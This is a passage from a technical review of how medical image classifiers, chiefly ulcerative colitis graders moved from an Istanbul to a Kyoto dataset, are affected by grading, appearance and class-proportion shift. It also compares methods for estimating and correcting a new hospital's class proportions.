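Observers may find it especially hard to agree on signs of severe disease. In *Analysis of Endoscopic Evaluation Reliability for Ulcerative Colitis in Histological Remission*, 42 observers had a kappa of 0.10 for spontaneous bleeding and 0.21 for ulceration, compared with 0.40 for a normal lining. However, these cases had no active microscopic inflammation, so bleeding and ulcers were presumably rare, and kappa tends to be low for rare findings even if observers seldom disagree.

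Dividing a continuous scale into grades adds to the problem. In *Using a Deep Learning Model to Address Interobserver Variability* (2023), five experts scored 254 rectal images on the UCEIS, a more finely divided colitis scale. Their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect), but when the researchers converted the scores into severity classes, kappa was 0.49. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but scores that differ by a single point fall into different classes whenever a boundary lies between them.

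A grading shift requires a consistent difference between hospitals, such as stricter standards at one of them. Disagreement among graders isn't enough, because if graders at both hospitals are inconsistent in the same way, a given image has the same chance of each label at both. For stricter standards alone to explain why Kyoto has a smaller share of severe images than Istanbul, Kyoto's experts would have to give a lower grade to three out of every four images labelled Mayo 3 in Istanbul. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in standards could contribute to the gap.

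Clinical trials try to prevent such differences through central reading, where the same small group scores examinations from every site. *Alternative Endoscopy Reading Paradigms Determine Score Reliability and Effect Size* (Reinisch, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that regulators advocate central reading for colitis trials, although it is uncertain whether the local doctor's score should also count.

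*A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) proposes a way to check for a grading shift when both hospitals have labelled images. The method trains one classifier on each hospital's images and tests it on the other's. The "net direction" of a classifier's errors is the share of its predictions above the test hospital's label minus the share below it. If hospital B grades more strictly, A's classifier will tend to grade B's images higher than B does, and B's classifier will tend to grade A's images lower than A does.

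In simulations, different grading thresholds made the two net directions differ, by as much as about 0.50 versus −0.35, while a change in average severity left both near zero. The difference was smaller on hip X-rays graded for arthritis, where the first classifier's net direction was already 0.12 on the kind of data it was trained on. When Ianatchkova lowered the grade that counted as arthritis in the second dataset, the net directions were −0.02 and 0.18. When 80% of the images with the lowest grade were removed, which changes only the proportions, both net directions were small and similar.

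Okuo and colleagues' networks also err in opposite directions. The one trained on LIMUC grades Kyoto's images too high, while the one trained in Kyoto grades almost every LIMUC image as Mayo 0. Okuo and colleagues oversampled the grades to equal numbers when training both networks, so differences in learned class proportions are unlikely to explain these errors.

Stricter grading in Kyoto would produce this pattern, but so would images that look more inflamed at the same severity, for instance because the endoscope makes the lining appear redder. Ianatchkova's simulations confirm that a change in how the disease looks can partly resemble a grading shift. Distinguishing the two would require the same doctors to grade a sample of images from both hospitals without knowing where each came from.

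### Different images

Okuo and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar images close together, to plot the features that their source-trained networks extracted from the Istanbul and Kyoto images. The two hospitals' images formed completely separate groups, which is direct evidence that the networks extract different features from them. Different class proportions wouldn't cause this separation, because all four grades occur at both hospitals and images of the same grade would overlap. The plot doesn't show how much the difference matters for grading, and some of it could come from harmless features such as image size or the frame around the picture.

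Hammouda and colleagues' four-grade network shows a clearer effect on grading, with accuracy falling from 0.78 on LIMUC to 0.61 in Wuhan. Errors of two or more grades increased even more, from 8 of 1,686 LIMUC images (0.5%) to 534 of 7,978 Wuhan images (6.7%). Even if all eight LIMUC errors had been on severe images, of which the test set has about 130, the rate of large errors within that grade would be about 6%, so a hospital with only severe images still wouldn't reach 6.7%. Eight errors give only a rough estimate, but just 40% of the Wuhan images show active disease, so a change in proportions can't explain the increase.

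Image appearance is probably part of the reason. The team processed every image to match the brightness, colour and texture statistics of one LIMUC reference image. This worked better than their other preprocessing methods in Wuhan and Atlanta, but not on LIMUC, whose images already resembled the reference. This matching can't remove differences in how doctors assigned the labels.

### Hospital cues as shortcuts

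Developers often pool images from several hospitals so that a classifier learns from more varied images. If the hospitals have different class proportions, recognizing the hospital helps the classifier predict the label. The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* by Zech and colleagues (2018). They pooled chest X-rays from a hospital system where pneumonia was common and one where it was rare. The network did better on new X-rays from those two systems than on X-rays from an outside system.

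The colitis data show how much such a cue could inflate a classifier's measured performance. Suppose someone pooled the LIMUC and Kyoto images to train a detector of severe disease. Istanbul supplied 81% of the severe images (865 of 1,062) but only 51% of the others. A rule that flagged every Istanbul image as severe would have an AUROC of 0.65 on the pooled data. Its AUROC within either hospital would be exactly 0.5, so testing each hospital separately would reveal the shortcut.

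Using the cue can be appropriate at the hospitals in the pool, because it is one way of applying each hospital's own class proportions, as Bayes' rule requires. It becomes harmful when the mix of patients at one of those hospitals changes, or at a third hospital whose images resemble Istanbul's, where the classifier would be biased toward predicting more severe disease because the endoscope is similar.

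Ianatchkova simulated an extreme form of this problem, in which a feature unrelated to the disease helped predict the label at one hospital. Accuracy across the two hospitals dropped substantially, and removing the feature from the data nearly restored it. In real images, such a feature is much harder to find and to remove without losing signs of disease.

### Testing which kind of shift has occurred

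A new hospital may have no labels, and then the classifier's predictions alone can't distinguish a change in class proportions from other differences. If the classifier predicts Mayo 2 and 3 more often there, the hospital may have more sick patients, or its endoscope may make healthy bowels look redder. These problems need different remedies, and correcting for proportions when the appearance has changed can make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

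*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for telling these cases apart. It compares unlabelled images from the target hospital with a labelled reference set that represents the data used to validate the classifier.

1. **Test for any difference.** An output test compares the probabilities that the classifier predicts for the two sets, one class at a time. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A feature test uses an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and measures how far apart the two sets are (their maximum mean discrepancy). To check whether chance could explain this distance, it repeatedly shuffles the images between the sets and measures again. With four Mayo grades there are five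 tests in all, so each must meet a stricter threshold, 0.01 instead of 0.05.
2. **Estimate the target proportions.** If either test finds a difference, an estimator infers the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs (the next section explains how).
3. **Resample the reference set.** Each class gets a new share, equal to its old share multiplied by its estimated proportion ratio, target over source.
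4. **Repeat the feature test.** If the difference has gone, the procedure reports label-proportion shift alone.
5. **Repeat the output test if a feature difference remains.** Appearance must then have changed. If the outputs differed at first but now match, the procedure reports both kinds of shift, and otherwise appearance shift alone.

For example, a reference set of 2,000 LIMUC images with the usual proportions would contain about 1,083, 541, 222 and 153 images graded Mayo 0, 1, 2 and 3. After resampling to Kyoto's proportions, it would contain 1,301, 389, 272 and 38. If only the proportions differed, the resampled set should be statistically indistinguishable from Kyoto's images, but Okuo and colleagues' plot suggests that the two would still differ.

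The paper defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y | x) fixed, but its method relies on p(x | y) staying fixed. It also writes the ratio as source over target in one equation and uses it as target over source in another.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on two chest X-ray collections (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), mammograms from six scanners (EMBED), and a combination of three retinal datasets (RETINA). They created shifts by selecting images to change the share of a diagnosis, of women, of a scanner or of a source dataset. The reference sets had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal images or 1,000 mammography examinations of four images each. They repeated each test 200 times.

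The two tests detected different kinds of change. The output test found fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women in the chest X-rays, and a quarter of the scanner changes in 250 mammography examinations. The feature test found at least 80% of those scanner changes with every encoder except one with random weights, but it missed more than half of the changes in class proportions. Encoders trained on unlabeled images detected subtle changes more often than the classifier's own features did, even when they were trained only on ordinary photographs.

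The table shows how often the full procedure correctly identified the type of shift. Appearance shift here includes changes in the share of women, and the averages cover several sizes of shift.

| Shift | Images from the target | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Class proportions only, all datasets | 500 | 85% |
| Class proportions only, all datasets | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source dataset only | 500 (1,000 for EMBED) | 89% |
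| Proportions and share of women, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Proportions and share of women, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Proportions and source dataset, RETINA | 1,000 | 100% |
| Proportions and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Proportions and scanner, EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |

The procedure was wrong more than a fifth of the time on the combined shifts in PadChest and EMBED, even with 1,000 images. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that 500 images are enough for more than 80% accuracy across all shifts and datasets. Combined shifts may be the most realistic cases, since hospitals usually differ in several ways at once.

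The method's logic is also weakest for combined shifts. The estimators in step 2 assume that images of each class look the same at both hospitals. If a new endoscope makes healthy bowels look inflamed, an estimator may overestimate the proportion of sick patients. Resampling to this wrong estimate could make the outputs match, and the procedure would then report a change in proportions that had not occurred.

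The experiments were also easier than real use because the team changed the proportions by selecting images by label within a single dataset, which guarantees that each class keeps its appearance. At a real hospital with milder patients, the images within a merged class would change as well, and the procedure would probably report an appearance shift. The procedure can't detect a grading shift, because it never uses the target hospital's labels.

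Sample size is also a concern for colitis. Images from one examination resemble each other, so treating them as independent leads to false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore kept the four images of each mammography examination together, although the false alarm rate on EMBED was still somewhat above the expected 5%. LIMUC has about 20 images per patient, so 500 colitis images might come from only 25 patients. With so few patients, a test could miss a difference that remains after resampling.

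### A retinal classifier that failed in several ways

Two of the datasets in RETINA, APTOS from India and Messidor-2 from France, show how large a mixed failure can be. Both contain photographs of the retina graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Grade 2 or higher counts as referable disease. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues trained a network on APTOS and tested it on 366 other APTOS images and 1,744 Messidor-2 images (*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, 2026).

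| Measure | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over five grades | 82.8% | 61.2% |
| Sensitivity for referable disease | 92.7% | 35.0% |
| Specificity for referable disease | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| AUROC for referable disease | 0.984 | 0.795 |
| Images truly of grade 0 | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| Images predicted as grade 0 | 53.8% | 86.4% |

The grade proportions differ by a total variation distance of 0.11, but accuracy fell by 0.22. If the network kept its APTOS recalls, its accuracy at Messidor-2's proportions would be about 84%, slightly higher than on APTOS. The change in proportions therefore doesn't explain any of the fall.

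A spectrum effect explains little of the lost sensitivity. Referable disease was milder in Messidor-2, where grade 4 made up 8% of referable images, compared with 24% in APTOS. Grade 3's share of referable images grew the most. The network missed 10 of 137 referable images in APTOS, and even if all ten had been grade 3, the new mix would have lowered sensitivity only to about 90%.

The network's probabilities for referable disease were also far too low on Messidor-2. The threshold that maximized sensitivity plus specificity was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. If only the class proportions had differed, the threshold would have been the same on both, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportions. Referable disease was rarer in Messidor-2 (26% of images, against 37%), so the proportion-ratio correction would have lowered the probabilities further and made the network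 miss more cases.

Choosing a new threshold using Messidor-2's labels raised sensitivity to 67.6%, but specificity fell to 77.7%. Boumeshed and colleagues also refitted the boundaries between all five grades. This raised the quadratic weighted kappa between the network's grades and the reference grades from 0.455 to 0.583, compared with 0.873 on APTOS. The rest of the loss reflects poorer ranking of sick and healthy eyes, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

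Two experiments showed that the network was sensitive to image appearance. The team normally enhanced the contrast of every image. When they skipped this step for Messidor-2, sensitivity dropped to 21.9% and AUROC to 0.750, although the images and labels were the same. Swapping the red and blue colour channels lowered kappa to 0.700 on APTOS and to 0.074 on Messidor-2, where almost no agreement beyond chance remained. Neither change caused the original failure, since the main test treated both datasets alike, but the results show that modest differences in cameras or processing could seriously reduce performance.

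Differences in grading may also have contributed. The Messidor-2 labels appear to come from a panel of three retina specialists who settled disagreements. APTOS used a different process, and in its training set the two photographs had different grades in 52 of the 221 near-identical pairs. The network recognized 16 of 30 grade 1 images in APTOS but 4 of 270 in Messidor-2, which could mean that the early signs looked different or that the graders used a different threshold for that grade. Boumeshed and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations.

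The size of the failure also depended on chance in training. Four networks that differed only in their random starting point had sensitivities between 16.0% and 35.0% on Messidor-2, and the main reported figure comes from the best of them. Their average kappa was 0.410, but Boumeshed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues that reached 0.642 on the same 1,744 images, also after training on APTOS. That network used higher-resolution images and thresholds calibrated on APTOS, so design choices made a large difference even though the shift in proportions was the same.

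## Estimating the new hospital's class proportions

Correcting a classifier for a new hospital requires that hospital's class proportions, but few hospitals have counted how many of their images show each grade. They can estimate the proportions from patient records, from a small sample of labelled images or from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled images. Using predictions takes almost no work and can cover thousands of images, but the estimates will be wrong if images of the same grade look different at the two hospitals.

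### Patient records

Colitis records give only the grade of each patient's worst image, so a patient with one severe image among 30 counts as a severe case. Patient proportions therefore overstate the share of severe images, sometimes by enough to reverse the correction. If 10% of Kyoto's patients had a worst grade of Mayo 3, using 10% as the share of Mayo 3 images would make that share 1.3 times LIMUC's, when the ratio based on images is 0.25. The correction would then raise the probability of severe disease when it should lower it.

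Records do set limits on the image proportions. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that no image can have a higher grade than its patient's recorded grade. In the same example, about 39 of Kyoto's 388 patients would have a worst grade of 3. Each would have about 26 images, at least one of them severe, so severe images would make up between 0.4% and 10% of the collection. This range is wide, but it can be used to rule out impossible estimates from other methods.

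A source hospital with grades for every image could help narrow the range. LIMUC's labels give the average mix of image grades for each worst grade a patient can have. Applying these mixes to the target hospital's patient counts gives an estimate of its image proportions. This works only if, at both hospitals, inflammation is distributed similarly along the colon and doctors photograph it similarly. The second condition is doubtful because the number of images per patient ranges from 1 to 105 within LIMUC alone.

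### A small labelled sample

Doctors at the target hospital can grade a random sample of images, but the sample must be large to estimate the shares of rare grades. If 1.92% of images are Mayo 3, as in Kyoto, a random sample of 100 contains none about 14% of the time (0.9808 to the power of 100). The estimated share is then zero, and a correction based on it would rule out severe disease in every future image.

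A sample of 400 images contains about 8 severe ones on average, and about 95% of such samples contain between 3 and 13. The estimated share of Mayo 3 would therefore usually fall between 0.75% and 3.25%, and the proportion ratio between 0.10 and 0.42. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true share would take about 5,100 images, half of the Kyoto collection. Yamaguchi and colleagues already describe the cost of having experts label about 400 images as extremely high.

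These calculations treat the images as independent, but images from the same patient resemble each other. If one image is severe, another from the same patient is more likely to be severe too, so it adds less information than an image from a different patient. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between two images from the same patient. With 20 images per patient and a correlation of 0.2 (a guess), 400 images provide about as much information as 83 independent ones.

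The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how staff choose the images. A random draw of 400 from the whole Kyoto archive would include about one image per patient and lose little information. Grading every image from 15 examinations would also yield about 400, but the estimate would depend heavily on whether one or two of those 15 patients had severe disease. If staff choose exactly one image per patient, they should weight each by the number of images that patient has in the archive, because patients with few images would otherwise count too much.

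### Counting predictions

The simplest estimate from unlabelled images is the share of them that the classifier assigns to each class. This estimate is biased even when the classifier works as well as it did at the source hospital. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 100 of 1,000 images at the target hospital show the disease. It flags 80 of the diseased images and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so the estimated prevalence is 17%, although the true prevalence is 10%.

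The Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists, removes this bias:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 10%. Sensitivity and specificity come from labelled source images that the classifier did not train on. Under label-proportion shift, they are the same at the target hospital.

If the detector's sensitivity or specificity differs between the hospitals, the correction can be badly wrong. Suppose specificity at the target hospital is actually 0.85, perhaps because its endoscope makes healthy tissue look redder. The detector then flags 215 images, and the formula gives a prevalence of 16% instead of 10%. The error is slightly larger when the disease is rarer. With a true prevalence of 2%, the estimate would be 9%.

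Patient records allow a partial check of the detector without new labels. If it looks for active colitis (Mayo 2 or 3), every image from a patient whose worst grade is 0 or 1 should be negative, so the share of these images it flags measures its false-alarm rate at the target hospital. This may understate the overall rate, because inactive stretches of bowel in patients with active disease elsewhere could be harder to classify.

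Dividing by 0.70 also enlarges random error. With a prevalence of 2% and only 200 unlabelled images, the detector would flag fewer than 10% of them in roughly one sample in four, and the formula would then give a negative estimate of prevalence.

Merging grades causes another error. The detector of active colitis in the previous section had a sensitivity of 80% in Istanbul but 73% in Kyoto, where fewer of the active images are severe. Using the Istanbul figure in Kyoto gives an active share of 14.0% instead of the true 15.5%. Estimating all four grades separately avoids this error.

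### Black box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extend the same idea to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator in 1966. It rests on one equation for each predicted class i:

share predicted as i at the target = Σ [share of class j predicted as i × p_target(j)], summed over all true classes j.

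The predicted shares, m, come from unlabelled target images, and the confusion matrix, C, comes from held-out source images. With four grades, there are four equations and four unknown true proportions, t. In matrix form, m = C t, so t = C⁻¹ m.

The table shows an invented confusion matrix. Its recalls are close to those of the ResNet18 tested on LIMUC, and all its errors are between neighbouring grades. The bottom row shows what this classifier would predict in Kyoto if images of each grade looked the same there.

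| True grade | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | True share in Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 65.1% |
| Mayo 1 | 20% | 65% | 15% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Mayo 2 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% | 13.6% |
| Mayo 3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 1.9% |
| All Kyoto images | 62.4% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 3.5% | |

Counting predictions would estimate severe disease at 3.5%, almost twice its true share, because more than half of the images predicted as Mayo 3 are really Mayo 2. Solving the four equations recovers the true proportions.

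The method requires that images of each class look the same at both hospitals, that every class at the target hospital also occur in the source data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The matrix isn't invertible if, for example, the classifier never predicts a rare grade. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes, which often solves this problem. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier can't tell apart, but this introduces the error described above for active colitis if the mix within the merged class differs between hospitals.

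They also prove a limit on the error. Let r be the vector of true proportion ratios and r̂ its estimate, with n held-out source images, m unlabelled target images and k classes. Then, with high probability,

‖r̂ − r‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × [‖r‖² log(n) / n + k log(m) / m],

where c is a constant. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies (how often each true class and predicted class occur together in the source data). It is zero when that matrix can't be inverted. The bound gets smaller with more images from either hospital, but it gets larger when the proportions differ a lot or the classifier confuses classes.

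The bound is more useful for identifying what affects the error than for calculating it. It applies only if n is greater than 80 log(n) / σ². Even for a perfect classifier, σ only equals the share of the rarest class, which is 0.077 for LIMUC. The condition would then require more than 160,000 held-out images, but LIMUC has only 11,276 images in total. Lipton and colleagues conclude that developers who can choose which classes to label, but don't know the target proportions, should collect equal numbers of examples from each class.

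Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. They resampled the images to shift the class proportions. On MNIST, the estimates from black box shift estimation improved faster with more data than those from kernel mean matching, an older method that compares the images themselves and became too slow beyond about 8,000 images. With very little data, black box shift estimation did worse than making no correction, partly because half of the labelled images were used to calculate the confusion matrix instead of to train the classifier for the final estimate.

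### Why neighbouring grades make estimates unstable

Class proportions are harder to estimate for colitis images than for digits because neighbouring Mayo grades look alike. Suppose a hospital had only Mayo 2 and Mayo 3 images, and the classifier predicted Mayo 3 for 75% of the Mayo 3 images and 15% of the Mayo 2 images. Estimating the true share of Mayo 3 involves dividing by the difference between these two rates, 0.60, so an error of one percentage point in the share predicted as Mayo 3 would become an error of 1.7 points in the estimate. If the rates were 55% and 35% instead, the same error would become 5 points.

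With the four-grade matrix above and Kyoto's proportions, about five unlabelled images carry as much information about the Mayo 3 share as one labelled image. The standard error of the estimated share is 1.5 percentage points with 400 unlabelled images, compared with 0.7 with 400 labelled ones. It falls to 0.3 points with 10,000 unlabelled images.

Adding target images doesn't remove errors in the confusion matrix. A held-out set of 1,686 images with LIMUC's proportions would contain about 187 images of Mayo 2. If the classifier predicts Mayo 3 for 15% of them, that estimate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. This alone adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to a severe share of 1.9%.

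A change in image appearance can distort the estimate more. If the classifier predicted Mayo 3 for 25% of Kyoto's Mayo 2 images instead of 15%, the estimated share of severe disease would be 4.4%, more than twice the true share, however many unlabelled images the hospital used. A random sample of 400 labelled images would almost never give an estimate that high. Because there is strong evidence that image appearance or grading differs between Istanbul and Kyoto, a few hundred labels would probably be more reliable than thousands of predictions.

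Regularised estimation is meant to limit the instability. Garg and colleagues describe it as a variant of black box shift estimation that adds a penalty, which grows as the proportion ratios move away from 1. When the data are weak, the estimate stays close to the source proportions. This makes extreme estimates less likely, but it also underestimates real differences and doesn't correct for changes in appearance.

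### Expectation-maximisation

Black box shift estimation usually treats a Mayo 3 prediction with a probability of 0.98 the same as one with 0.45. Saerens and colleagues' expectation-maximisation procedure uses the probabilities themselves. It has four steps:

1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate of the target proportions.
2. Multiply each target image's probabilities by the current proportion ratios, then rescale them to add up to 1.
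3. Average these corrected probabilities over all target images to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the earlier two-class example, disease prevalence is 20% at the source hospital and 4% at the target. The classifier gives a disease probability of 0.80 to 80 of the 1,000 target images and 0.05 to the other 920. These probabilities average 11.0%, which is the first estimate of the target prevalence. Correcting the probabilities with this estimate gives a new average of 7.6%, and the next two rounds give 6.1% and 5.3%. The estimate settles at 4.0%, the true prevalence.

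The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the proportions that make the observed target images most probable. *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood is concave in the proportions, so the procedure can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Expectation-maximisation needs calibrated probabilities, because step 2 treats each one as a true frequency. Suppose an overconfident version of the classifier gives 0.95 where it should give 0.80, and 0.01 where it should give 0.05. It flags the same images, but expectation-maximisation converges to 7.1% instead of 4.0%. Black box shift estimation based on predicted classes still gives 4.0%, because the confusion matrix hasn't changed. The overconfident classifier's average prediction at the source hospital is 19.8%, close to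 the true 20%, so checking only the average wouldn't reveal the problem.

Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the number of target images grows, under two conditions. The classifier must be calibrated for all classes together, and its confusion matrix, calculated from probabilities, must be invertible. If the classifier is uncalibrated, more target images shrink only part of their error bound, and the rest depends on the calibration error. In an example with two overlapping bell curves, they show that the error also grows with the size of the shift. An uncalibrated classifier that seems fine when the proportions haven't changed can therefore fail when they have.

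Garg and colleagues also explain why expectation-maximisation can be more precise. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, because it replaces every image's probabilities with the average for its predicted class. When they ran the maximum-likelihood method with only this information, it did about as well as black box shift estimation. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes a compromise for two classes, in which the predicted probabilities are sorted into bins. More bins preserve more information but leave fewer source images in each bin for checking the frequencies.

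### Choosing a calibration method

Developers often calibrate a network by temperature scaling, which divides its raw class scores by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities. This can make all predictions less confident, but it can't correct a tendency to give one particular class too much probability. Alexandari and colleagues add an adjustment b for each class:

p(y | x) = exp(z_y / T + b_y) / Σ exp(z_k / T + b_k), summed over all classes k,

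where z_y is the network's raw score for class y. They choose T and the adjustments to fit held-out source images. They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling.

On CIFAR-10, with 8,000 images and the most extreme shifts, expectation-maximisation estimated the proportion ratios with a mean squared error of 0.0206 without calibration and 0.0240 with ordinary temperature scaling. With bias correction, the error fell to 0.0005. Regularised estimation had an error of 0.0019 either way, so it was more accurate than expectation-maximisation unless bias correction was used.

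Researchers disagree about which source proportions to use in the ratios. Alexandari and colleagues use the classifier's average predictions on held-out source images. They found that counting the labels instead could make results much worse if the calibration lacked bias correction. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found that counting labels worked better. The choice should matter little after bias-corrected calibration, because fitting the adjustments makes the average predictions match the label proportions on the images used for the fit.

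### A test on retinal photographs

Alexandari and colleagues also tested the estimators on photographs of the retina with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. They used 3,514 labelled images that had served as the validation set for an existing network. In each of 100 trials, they set aside 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of these to calibrate the network and estimate its confusion matrix. They sampled the rest to change the share of healthy eyes from 73% to either 50% or 90%, keeping the relative proportions of the disease grades the same.

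The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated proportion ratios, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Calibration | 50% healthy, 500 images set aside | 50% healthy, 1,500 set aside | 90% healthy, 500 set aside | 90% healthy, 1,500 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, predicted classes | None | 695.5 | 1.75 | 370.2 | 0.74 |
| Black box, probabilities | None | 12.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.088 |
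| Regularised, probabilities | None | 1.95 | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| Expectation-maximisation | None | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.112 | 0.081 |
| Expectation-maximisation | Temperature scaling | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Expectation-maximisation | Bias-corrected | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.069 | 0.036 |

The enormous errors for predicted classes probably come from a few trials in which the confusion matrix was almost impossible to invert. This can happen when some grades are rare, and regularisation and expectation-maximisation largely avoid it. Bias-corrected calibration helped here too, but much less than on CIFAR-10. When 90% of the eyes were healthy, regularised estimation without calibration did almost as well.

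Even the best results were imprecise. When half of the eyes were healthy, the true ratio was 1.85 for each disease grade and 0.68 for healthy eyes. A mean squared error of 0.30 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.55 per ratio. The rarest grades probably account for most of this error. The test was also easier than a real change of hospital because all the images came from one dataset, so each grade looked the same before and after the shift.

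Roschewitz and colleagues' procedure for identifying the type of shift gives indirect evidence about the accuracy of such estimates on other medical images. It correctly identified most shifts in which only the class proportions changed, so its estimates of those proportions must often have been close enough for that purpose. This doesn't show how accurate they were for each class.

### Newer estimators

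Wen, Betken and Hang (2024), in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*, work backwards from the target images to the known source proportions. They look for ratios r that satisfy, for every class y,

p_source(y) = average over target images of [p_source(y | x) / Σ r(k) p_source(k | x)], with the sum over all classes k.

The denominator measures how common images like x are at the target hospital relative to the source. Dividing by it gives less weight to images that are over-represented at the target, so with the correct ratios, the average equals the source proportions. In the two-class example, the correct ratios of 0.2 for disease and 1.2 for health recover the source prevalence of 20%. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) presents a version that uses kernel methods, which compare images by similarity.

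On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs in 100 classes, Wen and colleagues report a median squared error of 0.109 for the new method under the most extreme shift. The error was 0.231 for expectation-maximisation, 1.12 for regularised estimation and 1.70 for black box shift estimation, all with bias-corrected calibration. Under the mildest shift, the new method was only slightly more accurate than expectation-maximisation, with an error of 0.144 against 0.153.

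The gain may not carry over to colitis. Once expectation-maximisation has converged, dividing both sides of its averaging step by r(y) gives the equation that Wen and colleagues solve, for every class with a share above zero. The two methods should therefore differ mainly in how they treat classes missing from the target data and how they calculate the source proportions. In the CIFAR-100 tests, 90 of the 100 classes were missing from the target data, whereas most hospitals see all four Mayo grades.

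Zhang and colleagues' incremental prior update starts by counting the predicted classes of the images the classifier is most confident about. The lowest recall of any class on held-out source images determines how many images this first count includes. The method then goes through the remaining images from most to least confident, correcting each image's probabilities using the current count and adding its most probable class to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting proportions to correct all the images' probabilities and counts their most probable classes again.

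On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected calibration and 2,500 held-out images, this method had a mean squared error of 0.0021 under extreme shifts and 0.0003 under mild shifts, compared with 0.0032 and 0.0012 for expectation-maximisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently does better, but on MNIST with ordinary temperature scaling, it did worse than expectation-maximisation in all nine settings. Without calibration, regularised estimation was much more accurate than both methods under extreme shifts on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 held-out images, its error was 0.0026, compared with 0.0094 for Zhang and colleagues' method and 0.0104 for expectation-maximisation.

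Counting only each image's most probable class can underestimate a rare grade that resembles a common one. In the two-class example, the incremental method would start with the 920 images that have a disease probability of 0.05, since the classifier is most confident about those. It would count all of them as healthy and set the disease's share to zero. Every later correction would multiply the disease probability by zero, so the final estimate would be 0% instead of 4%. This example is extreme because the classifier gives only two different outputs, but Mayo 3 images that look like Mayo 2 could cause a similar error.

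The experiments on the incremental update used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and those on class probability matching used these two plus CIFAR-100. These datasets contain only digits and everyday photographs, most of which clearly belong to one class. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform on grades that divide a continuous scale.

### Proportions that keep changing

A hospital's class proportions can change again after the first estimate, for example when more patients start an effective drug. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply black box shift estimation to each new batch of unlabelled images, using the original confusion matrix. Some estimated proportions can be negative when batches are small. They keep these negative values when updating the classifier, because replacing them with zero would bias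 the estimates.

Lipton and colleagues point out that using images from a longer period reduces random error but makes the estimate less current. For the invented colitis classifier, estimating the share of severe disease (Mayo 3) from 200 independent Kyoto images would give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than the share itself. Even if that share doubled, the hospital would need roughly 1,000 independent images for the increase to equal two standard errors.

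## Correcting probabilities and decisions without retraining

A hospital with a trained classifier and an estimate of its own class proportions can correct the predicted probabilities, and it can also change the decision rule that turns them into one answer. Neither step changes the network, so neither can help where the network gives an inflamed bowel a lower score for inflammation than a healthy one.

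### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, the divisor T. In logarithms, the proportion-ratio correction is

log p_target(y | x) = log p_source(y | x) + log r(y) + constant,

so each class needs its own number added to its score. For a classifier trained on LIMUC and used in Kyoto, these numbers are +0.18, −0.33, +0.20 and −1.39 for Mayo 0 to 3. No single T can reproduce them, and no T changes which score is the largest. Take the image from earlier with outputs of 0.45 for Mayo 3 and 0.35 for Mayo 2. With T = 2 these become 0.36 and 0.32, and with T = 0.5 they become 0.58 and 0.35. The right values for Kyoto are 0.16 and 0.60.

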